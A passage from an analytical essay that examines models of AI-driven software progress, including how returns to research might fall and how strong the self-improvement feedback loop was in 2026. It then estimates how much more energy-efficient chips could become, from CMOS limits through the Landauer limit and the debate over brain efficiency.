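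An extreme explosion is more likely in the gradual-automation version because Davidson and Houlden also changed other inputs. Since this version starts earlier, they removed the last adjustment to r, which raised its median back to 1.7, and added three years to the distance to the limit. Davidson has said that the explosion would be slower than in the main version if those inputs stayed the same. The comparison is therefore more useful as a test of r and the distance than as a test of gradual automation. It also shows how much the result depends on the last adjustment to r, which is one of the least certain steps in the estimate.

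Davidson reran the analysis with the top of the range for the distance to the limit raised by 6 OOMs. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. The chance of three years in one year hardly changed, because an explosion can get that far even if the limit isn't distant.

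All of these versions leave out the chips that the company would probably keep adding. Davidson thinks tripling computation would make the rest of an explosion two or three times as fast but would increase its size much less. Progress slows quickly once r is below 1, so an explosion that would have brought ten years of progress might bring eleven with the extra computation.

### If returns fall earlier or later

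The steady fall of r is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say it "could easily be very wrong in either direction." Returns might collapse far from the limit if further progress requires huge experiments that the company can't afford, or they might stay about the same until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

The following figures show how much the way r falls matters in the median case. They all use an initial r of 1.2, a p of 0.3, an initial speed-up of 8 and a limit of 11 years, and differ only in how r falls.

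| How r falls | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| Steadily to zero a quarter of the way to the limit | 2.3 years |
| Steadily to zero halfway to the limit | 3.2 years |
| Steadily to zero at the limit (the paper's assumption) | 4.4 years |
| Not at all until the last OOM | More than 10 years |

In the last case, the pace rises to about 17 times its starting value, and ten years of software progress happens in just over ten months. Everything else is the same as in the median run, so changing one untested assumption turns a moderate explosion into one that Davidson and Houlden consider unlikely.

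We can't tell from the history of AI which of these is right, because nobody has watched a kind of software approach its effective limit from 10 OOMs away. A steady fall is a reasonable compromise. The compute bottleneck is a reason to expect an earlier fall, since it could make progress much harder while there was still plenty of room in principle. This uncertainty makes the limit a poor guide to where an explosion would stop, which could be anywhere from the first quarter of the available room to nearly the end of it.

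### A decade of progress in a year

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that automated AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, 5 or more OOMs, into a year or less. He argued that the huge increase in research labour would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also doubted that algorithms would hit their limit before progress reached that level, because the previous decade had produced about 5 OOMs and today's methods are still crude.

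Aschenbrenner's decade of progress is about half as large as the ten-year explosion that Davidson and Houlden consider unlikely, because he counts only software progress and they count overall progress. Ten years of software progress is five years in their terms. Their median run produces 4.4 years of progress in the first year, or about 5.3 OOMs of training efficiency at their conversion of four doublings a year, which is very close to Aschenbrenner's figure. Ho puts the chance of such a year at only about 15%.

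*AI 2027* describes a faster explosion. Davidson and Houlden calculate very roughly that its median scenario has six years of progress in eight months, then perhaps another four years of progress in the next five months. They give about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than that.

### The case for an early slowdown

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI progress is unlikely to keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that bottlenecks would slow progress, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement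 in abilities such as playing chess.

The transistor example is weaker than it first appears, because ideas can become much harder to find without ending an explosion, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. An 18-fold rise in researchers is about four doublings, and the number of transistors per chip doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r was about 5 by Davidson and Houlden's measure. If each of those twenty doublings had also doubled the number of researchers, as better software does once AI does the research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

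The argument about linear improvement is better, but it's more about what an explosion would achieve than whether it would happen. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of ability. They would agree that a millionfold increase adds six steps in capability rather than making AI a million times more intelligent. This doesn't settle whether six steps are enough to leave people far behind.

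Thorstad's conclusion is also closer to Davidson and Houlden's than it may seem. Their median explosion stops accelerating after less than two years' worth of progress and never again becomes self-sustaining. It is dramatic because of the first jump, when a company suddenly gets 900 times as much research labour. So a sceptic who argues only that acceleration can't last long hasn't shown that the first year would be uneventful.

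Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* comes closer to disputing the first jump. It accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential because friction at each stage wastes part of the gain. The more agents and computation a company puts into a problem, the more of their work is repetition. This repetition would mean a lower λ in Davidson and Houlden's equation, which would make the first jump smaller and lower r. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.6 and the other exponents were unchanged, r would be 0.8 and progress would slow from the first day.

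### How strong the loop is in 2026

In figures from Cunningham and colleagues, each point of capability raises research productivity by 9%, but sustaining an acceleration requires 15%. The feedback loop therefore has roughly 60% of the strength it needs. In their models, a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of all its links. For example, a 10% improvement in AI might raise research productivity by 5%, which might improve the next AI by 8%. The second improvement is smaller than the first, even though every link has a positive effect.

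The 60% figure is consistent with a median r of 1.2, because Davidson and Houlden's estimate is for a company where AI does all the research. Until AI does all of it, people still do part of the work, so doubling the software doesn't double the total labour. Suppose it multiplies labour by only 2^φ, where φ is less than 1. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, progress then accelerates only if r × φ is above 1. With r = 1.2, φ has to be above about 0.83, so the loop could be too weak to accelerate progress for years and become strong enough only when automation is nearly complete.

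Automation is far from complete. AI does 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic, which suggests a modest speed-up so far. If people had to do the other 74% and spent all their freed time on it, they could get through about 1.35 times as much work. This estimate is rough, since some of what AI does may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. The speed-up still seems far below the 8-fold speed-up at the start of the median explosion, although AI's share of the work has been rising quickly.

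AI could also become better at research tasks without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop that improved only narrow capabilities could look like an explosion inside an AI company while changing little outside it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation can't represent this because it treats capability as a single number.

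Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider the opposite possibility, where progress in AI spreads to other sectors and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth (a singularity) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But many more chips could be built in six years, so the result isn't a forecast for a fixed chip stock. Software with a ceiling couldn't produce endless growth by itself.

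Observers may struggle to tell when the loop becomes strong enough. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two members of Cunningham's team complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. A company can truthfully say that AI is improving AI long before progress sustains its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also warns that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, for instance, each doubling of software at first takes only 3.4% less time than the last, which would be almost impossible to notice in AI companies' noisy data.

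If companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single company would be on its own. The 2026 estimates could miss this transition if they covered only one company. To detect it, researchers would need to measure how much each new model speeds up work on its successor and how much of that gain reaches other companies, and compare both with how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

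## How much more efficient conventional chips can become

Gains from better chips would multiply the gains from software. Davidson and colleagues expect that conventional chips, which use CMOS transistors, could do about 200 times as much computation per joule as they do now, a gain of roughly 2 OOMs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated this number in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

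### Why count operations per joule

Davidson and colleagues measure chip efficiency in FLOP/J to keep it separate from the power supply. Total computation is the energy used by chips multiplied by their FLOP/J. The world used about 5 × 10^20 joules of primary energy in 2021. In a summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their estimated efficiency limit could turn this much energy into about 10^35 FLOP, roughly ten billion times what it took to train GPT-4.

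Power is also a growing concern for AI companies. NVIDIA promotes its newest system by its output per megawatt, as if electricity were scarcer than chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

FLOP/J leaves out the price of a chip, which is still much more than the cost of its electricity. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. Running it at its full 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Eliminating its electricity use entirely would therefore cut the total cost by less than a tenth. Epoch AI tracks price separately and finds that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

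It also leaves out memory. NVIDIA (2026) stresses that a data centre's performance depends on moving data as well as on peak computing speed.

A more efficient chip adds no computation until someone has made and installed it. A supply of 100 megawatts can power about 143,000 H100s, ignoring cooling and other equipment. If a new chip were as fast as an H100 but used 1/200 as much energy, it would take almost 30 million of them to use the full 100 megawatts, more than the equivalent of all the AI chips in the world today. To get 200 times the computation from the same power supply, a company would need much faster chips or far more of them.

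### The energy cost of one operation

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and it sends the results along metal wires. Ho and colleagues add up the energy that each of these takes:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

E is the energy per operation, so the maximum FLOP/J is 1/E. In the first term, Q_S is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch. In the second term, N is the number of wires the chip has to charge, L is their average length, C_L is their capacitance per metre (how much charge a metre of wire holds per volt), and V is the supply voltage. The formula covers only conventional digital chips, not those that compute with light or analog signals, compute inside their memory, or recover the energy they use for switching.

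| Input | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q_S) | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J | This is far enough above the Landauer limit, the minimum for erasing a bit, to make switching reliable |
| Switches per operation (N_T) | 30–3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps only a tenth of them switch each time, but control circuits could add a factor of ten |
| Capacitance of wires (C_L) | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 F/m | The top is today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007, and the bottom is ten times better |
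| Length of wires (L) | 12.5–190 nm | Wires are about five times as long as the spacing between transistors, which could fall from 48 nm to between 2.5 and 38 nm |
| Number of wires (N) | 30–3,000 | Each switch charges at least one wire |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 V | Today's chips use about 0.7 V |

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives a simple point estimate:

1. Switching takes 1.73 × 10^−19 × 300, or about 5.2 × 10^−17 J.
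2. Charging the wires takes 6.32 × 10^−11 × 4.87 × 10^−8 × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5 × 10^−17 J.
3. The total is 1.07 × 10^−16 J, so a joule pays for about 9.3 × 10^15 operations.

Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values from the ranges. Their geometric mean is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, about half the point estimate. The two costs add up, so efficiency is low whenever either one is high, which pulls the average down. (The range they print for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, seems to use V instead of V². With V², it would be 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The main result doesn't appear to contain this mistake.)

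This limit is for 4-bit operations, whereas the H100's performance is usually given for 16-bit operations. The H100 performs about 10^15 of these 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit limit is then 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's efficiency (2.3 OOMs).

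Their summary gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold, which is roughly one standard deviation (0.7 OOMs) on each side of the central estimate. Even if the model is right, there's about a one in three chance that the limit lies outside this range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same central estimate but allows for two standard deviations, from 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/J. With the same conversion to 16 bits, efficiency could still improve anywhere from 7-fold to 4,500-fold.

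### Voltage and leakage

The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a wire at 0.2 V needs about a twelfth of the energy it needs at 0.7 V.

In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 V. But at room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 0.06 V to change its current tenfold, so at 0.036 V it would carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues think correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the energy saved by the lower voltage. They cite tests in which circuits used the least energy at around 0.2 V, and another group's argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 V. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the limit is 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/J at 0.2 V and 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 0.5 V, about a threefold difference.

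Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* describes a transistor that needs less than 0.06 V for each tenfold change in current, which could make lower voltages practical. The device may not count as conventional CMOS, though, because Ho and colleagues exclude engineered nanomaterials from that category.

Transistors also leak current while they are off, but Ho and colleagues leave this out of the formula because modern transistors leak so little. By their figures, leakage from an H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 0.01 watts, compared with the 3.4 watts its 16-bit computing would take at the estimated limit.

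However, this treats leakage and voltage as separate problems. To keep a chip fast at a low supply voltage, engineers usually have to lower the voltage at which its transistors turn on, and each reduction of 0.06 V makes them leak about ten times as much. A reduction of 0.18 V would increase the leakage current a thousandfold. At the mid-range supply voltage, leakage would then waste about 4 watts, which is more than the computing itself would use. Future transistors might leak less to begin with, but the model's most optimistic voltages are probably incompatible with negligible leakage.

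### Wires and memory

To estimate how much wire each transistor charges, Ho and colleagues worked backwards from the H100's power use. If all of its power went into charging wires, and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each of those transistors would charge about 240 nm of wire. This is five times the spacing between transistors in the most advanced chips, and Ho and colleagues assume this ratio will stay the same as transistors shrink. At the low end of their range, transistors would be 2.5 nm apart, which is about five repeating units of silicon's crystal structure.

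The industry is much less optimistic. The 2022 edition of its technology roadmap projected a spacing of 38 nm by 2037, a supply voltage of 0.6 V and no improvement in capacitance. With 300 switches per operation, the formula then gives 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 4 bits, about 11 times better than the H100, or 1 OOM. The roadmap doesn't establish what is physically possible, but most of the 200-fold gain depends on improvements to wires and voltage that the industry didn't expect by 2037.

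The model also includes only the short wires inside a chip's arithmetic units. Fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^−12 J, as much as an H100 uses for seven 16-bit operations. At the estimated limit, the same energy would power more than 20,000 4-bit operations. Unless memory also improved, a chip near the limit would have to reuse every bit tens of thousands of times or spend most of its energy fetching data. Ho and colleagues can reasonably ignore this when estimating an upper bound, but it makes 200-fold an optimistic estimate for practical chips.

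### Numerical precision and double counting

The square rule comes from long multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two 4-bit numbers need 16 of these single-digit multiplications, and two 16-bit numbers need 256.

Real chips gain less from using fewer bits. NVIDIA rates its newest chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers, a ratio of 8.75 rather than 16. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar multiplies speed by the number of bits, which treats a 16-bit operation as worth only four 4-bit ones. The choice of rule changes how far the H100 is from the limit:

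| Cost of a 16-bit operation compared with a 4-bit one | Limit at 16 bits | Room above the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (square rule) | 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J | 207-fold |
| 8.75 times (Rubin's ratio) | 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J | About 380-fold |
| 4 times (proportional to bits) | 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | About 830-fold |

The square rule is therefore the most cautious of the three. Rubin's ratio partly reflects how NVIDIA chose to divide the chip, so it isn't strong evidence about the limit.

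Lower precision takes both hardware and software improvements, so an estimate of effective compute can also count its gains twice. Chip designers have to build circuits for 4-bit numbers, which let a Rubin chip perform 8.75 times as many operations for the same energy. AI developers also have to find ways to train good models with such coarse numbers. Adding the extra operations to the chip gains and the new training methods to the software gains counts the same 0.9 OOMs twice. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, lists number formats among the improvements in hardware, which is fine as long as nobody also counts them as software.

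The simplest solution is to compare chips at the same precision, as Ho and colleagues do, so their 207-fold gain doesn't include any benefit from using fewer bits. Comparing the 4-bit limit with the H100's 16-bit efficiency would give a gain of about 3,300-fold, or 3.5 OOMs. Anyone who uses this larger number has to leave low-precision training out of the software estimate. Developers also can't repeat the gain from lower precision many times, because a 4-bit number has only four bits left to remove.

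### How much the newest chips have used up

NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, followed by the Blackwell generation in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. NVIDIA often advertises "sparse" speeds, which apply when half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The comparison below uses "dense" speeds, which don't depend on skipping zeros.

The power figures are less certain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts a Blackwell B200 at about 1,000 watts and a Rubin chip at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power by 500 watts to reach the higher figure. The table halves Sharma's figure for sparse computation to get Blackwell's 16-bit efficiency. It derives Blackwell's 4-bit speed from another Tom's Hardware report, which says Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit training.

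| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/J | Room left at 16 bits | 4-bit FLOP/J | Room left at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207-fold | Not supported | – |
| Blackwell | About 2 × 10^12 | About 150-fold | About 10^13 | About 470-fold |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 130–170-fold | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 240–310-fold |

At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.2–1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and may be no better than Blackwell. Four years of development have used up 0.1–0.2 of the 2.3 OOMs. At 4 bits, where the chip and the limit can be compared without conversion, efficiency could still improve more than 200-fold before reaching the limit.

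This is slower than the longer-term trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) would imply a gain of about 3.8-fold in four years. NVIDIA seems to have put most of its effort into lower precision instead. The H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, while Rubin performs 17.5 × 10^15 and is 2.7–3.4 times as energy-efficient at 8 bits. If efficiency at 16 bits returned to growing 40% a year, chips would use up the remaining room for improvement in about fifteen years.

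NVIDIA's figures for a whole data centre are similar. The company says 40,000 Rubin chips fit into a 100-megawatt site, which works out at 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, the site's power management allows more computing from a fixed power budget.

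NVIDIA claims much larger gains in the work its chips do per watt. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin systems produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the latest Blackwell systems when running AI agents. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims gains of up to 10 or 20 times for those Blackwell systems over the H100's generation, depending on the model. Multiplied together, these gains would be 300-fold to 600-fold, more than the whole 200-fold, but the tests were too different to combine properly.

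These claims are consistent with chips still being below the limit, because they are about output per megawatt rather than operations per joule. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can produce much more without becoming more efficient at arithmetic. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, compared with about 8 for the B200. Lower precision and better software probably explain much of the rest of the gain. FLOP/J can therefore badly understate how much more useful a new generation of chips is. But these gains can't continue indefinitely, because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time.

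### Newer estimates of the limit

The floor of around 10^−13 J per operation that *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for CMOS can't be general, because Rubin already exceeds the equivalent 10^13 operations per joule when it works with 4-bit numbers. Such a floor would leave chips almost no room to improve. The paper cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their limit is far higher, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J even for 16-bit numbers.

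Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) offer a better check in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* because they start from the physics of a single transistor. In their simulations, one of today's best transistors uses 3–5 × 10^−17 J per switch. They estimate that reliable switching needs at least 4 × 10^−19 J, which leaves room for a 75-fold to 125-fold improvement. If the rest of the chip improved by the same factor, the total would be about 2 OOMs, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so AI chips might be able to use slightly less than 4 × 10^−19 J per switch.

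However, the rest of the chip might not improve as much as the transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues report that wires account for up to about half of a chip's energy use. If wires used half and didn't improve, even transistors that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency. Mamaluy and colleagues conclude that better digital switches alone can't deliver the gains they want. They favour analog circuits, which could replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication with a few transfers of charge, but these circuits fall outside Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS.

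A US Department of Energy roadmap aims for a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and 1,000-fold within twenty, but these goals aren't forecasts and aren't restricted to conventional chips. For conventional chips, 2 OOMs is still a reasonable central estimate, but only if wires and memory improve about as much as transistors do. If they improve only as much as the chip industry's roadmap projected, the gain would be closer to 1 OOM.

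## The Landauer limit and reversible computing

Engineers could go beyond the 2 OOMs of efficiency gains left in conventional chips if they found a replacement for CMOS transistors. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about 6 OOMs more efficient in total as they approach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The extra 4 OOMs would multiply effective compute by another 10,000. Nobody has built a chip that comes close to this limit, so the estimate rests on a law of physics and a guess about how many bits a computer has to erase.

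### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0 without checking whether it holds a 0 or a 1. Both starting values lead to the same result, but the laws of physics never let two different states of the world merge into one. Since the cell no longer records its old value, the difference must survive in the surroundings, as a slightly different motion of atoms. This adds disorder to the surroundings, which heats them.

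In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, according to Physics World. T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), and ln 2, about 0.693, comes from the two values the bit could have had. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 J. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

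This amount of heat is so small that nobody could measure it for fifty years. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first successful measurement. The experimenters used a laser to create two resting positions for a tiny bead, representing 0 and 1, and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit but doesn't save energy overall. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 71 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into a warm room, and even a perfect one would need about 70 joules of work for every joule it removed. That cancels the whole saving, and real refrigerators need much more work.

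### From erasures to operations

Davidson and colleagues convert the limit into FLOP/J by estimating how many bits an operation erases. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers (16 bits) and returns one (8 bits), so it erases 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. They put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs.

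The starting point of 10^13 operations per joule was too high when the estimate was published in early 2025, because an H100 performs only about 3 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. It's about right now, since Rubin performs 0.8–1.0 × 10^13.

Ten erasures per operation is far too few for any multiplier that works like today's. The 4-bit design that Ho and colleagues start from has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The same layout for 8-bit numbers needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each AND gate produces one bit and each adder produces two, a sum and a carry, so one multiplication produces 64 + 2 × 56 = 176 bits, which the next multiplication erases by overwriting them.

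Estimates of erasures per operation based on transistor counts are even higher. Ho and colleagues assume 30–3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and scale that number with the square of the bit width, which gives 120–12,000 for an 8-bit operation. A switch isn't quite the same as an erasure, but in a conventional chip nearly every switch dissipates a signal's energy.

The Landauer minimum of kT ln 2 per erasure is also too low for a conventional chip. If only that much energy separated a 0 from a 1, the random motion of atoms would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. A common figure for a very reliable bit is one electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^−19 J, about 56 times the minimum.

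The table shows how much room chips would have above 10^13 FLOP/J under different assumptions.

| Erasures per 8-bit operation | At the minimum energy | At 10 times the minimum | At 1 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs |
| 100 | 5.5 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 3.8 OOMs |
| 1,000 | 4.5 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |

To use only 10 erasures per operation, a chip would have to preserve or undo almost all of its intermediate bits instead of overwriting them, which is what reversible computing does. Davidson and colleagues present 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J as a rough limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip could reach it only by working reversibly inside each operation. If a chip overwrites its intermediate results, as all commercial chips do, about 4 OOMs looks like a better guess at the ceiling, even with ideal switches and wires.

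### What would have to replace CMOS

When each input to the model from Ho and colleagues is set to the middle of its range, an 8-bit operation takes about 1,200 switches at 1.7 × 10^−19 J each, and charging the wires uses about as much energy again. To reach 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, engineers would have to make each switch use 60 times less energy, discard 120 times fewer bits per operation, and nearly eliminate the energy used to charge the wires. Together, these changes would improve energy efficiency by a factor of about 15,000.

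There's a good argument that wires in chips could lose far less energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that a wire can carry a signal well above the electrical noise with only about 0.7 millivolts, while an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that's much easier. But the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so wires lose about 500,000 times (nearly 6 OOMs) more energy at 500 millivolts than they would at 0.7.

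Short wires might not gain the full 6 OOMs in energy efficiency. Byrnes allows that sending a bit might always take up to about 20 kT, however short the distance. Ho and colleagues estimate that each switching transistor in an H100 charges about 240 nm of wire, which takes 2.4 × 10^−17 J at 0.7 volts, or about 280 times 20 kT. If sending a bit does always take 20 kT, these wires could improve by only about 2.5 OOMs.

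To run wires at such a low voltage, a chip would need either a tiny converter at every transistor to raise the voltage again, or a different kind of switch. Byrnes lists several candidates:

- Mechanical switches open and close by physical contact. The moving part can carry the charge of many electrons, so a small voltage is enough to move it, but it may be slow or get stuck.
- Tunnel transistors control whether electrons can pass through an energy barrier, instead of raising and lowering the barrier. Byrnes is fairly sure, but not certain, that this works even in theory.
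- Magnetic switches use a current to flip a magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection. They are fast, but with known materials the difference between on and off is too small.

He thinks at least some of these approaches have no fundamental obstacle, but he isn't counting on any of them reaching commercial chips.

More recent work is also at an early stage. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* describes a 2026 experiment in which physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor as a memory bit. They estimate that erasing the bit could take about five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin, not counting the energy used for refrigeration. They reached this estimate by shaking the whirlpool back and forth and running simulations, without measuring an actual erasure. The estimate is for a bit driven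 at 150 kilohertz, about 12,000 times slower than an H100's clock. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended against publishing it.

Extropic, a chip startup, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) propose using thermal noise as part of the computation instead of suppressing it. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports a claimed gain of up to 10,000-fold for certain AI computations. That would cover the 4 OOMs, but the researchers have only run simulations so far. No existing device shows that a complete chip could work near the Landauer limit, or that factories could mass-produce such chips.

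### How efficient the brain is

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which is 5.8 OOMs below the ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, the gap could be from 3.8 to 7.8 OOMs.

The brain is much weaker evidence of room for improvement in chips than in training methods, because chips are already nearly as energy-efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it is only about five times as efficient as Rubin is with 8-bit numbers. If it performs 10^14, as Greenblatt estimates, Rubin is already more efficient.

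The comparison is a reason to doubt that the ceiling can be reached. Food was scarce for most of our ancestors, so natural selection favored saving energy, yet evolution ended up nearly 6 OOMs short. Evolution may have been unable to produce the devices that would do better, but they may also be impossible for anyone to build, in which case the practical limit is much lower.

### Cannell's argument

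Jacob Cannell argues for a much lower limit in *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post. He explains that if the brain is 6 OOMs below the practical limits, hardware could keep improving by about 6 OOMs after it matches the brain. That is two decades of progress, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time. But if the brain is already near the limits, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve.

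He calculates the least energy that a machine like the brain could use:

- Reliability. A bit with an energy of kT ln 2, about 0.02 eV, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it's wrong about 1% of the time, and a computer that needs to be very reliable has to spend about 1 eV.
- Wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on and pay for it. At 0.1–1 eV per tile, the brain's nerve fibres need 0.1–1 watts to carry about 10 bits per second each.
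- Synapses. A synapse multiplies signals by letting charged particles through, and random variation in their number limits its precision. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 eV each, or another 0.1–1 watts for the whole brain.

The total is 0.2–2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about one OOM of the limit for its size. He estimates that 2021 chips were within 1–2 OOMs of their limits, and probably closer to 1 OOM once wires are included.

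### The replies

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a prize contest to test these claims, and Cannell helped fund it. The contest drew more than 100 comments, and most of the best ones criticised the wiring argument.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, points out that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so physics sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Byrnes also rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit from their neighbour, because when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises along the whole wire almost at once.

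Another participant found a counterexample in a commercially available coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the calculation for a 100-metre length. If 1 watt goes in, 0.094 watts come out and the other 0.906 watts turn into heat. According to information theory, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second at that power. The loss is therefore about 0.06 × 10^−15 J per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 × 10^−15 J that Cannell gives as the minimum. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip, but it shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a fundamental physical limit.

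DaemonicSigil agrees that a reliable bit needs much more energy than kT ln 2, but says a computer doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil's *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* describes how to avoid this. The computer lowers the barrier between the two states, then raises the energy of the unwanted state slowly enough for the particle to leave before the lift takes much energy. Cannell replied that moving the barrier reliably must itself use energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, so moving it creates no new information to erase.

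Michael Frank, a leading reversible computing researcher whom both sides had cited, joined the discussion and said that conventional chips do dissipate all of the signal's energy, and that cleverer methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2. But these methods generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to control the process, which could be substantial.

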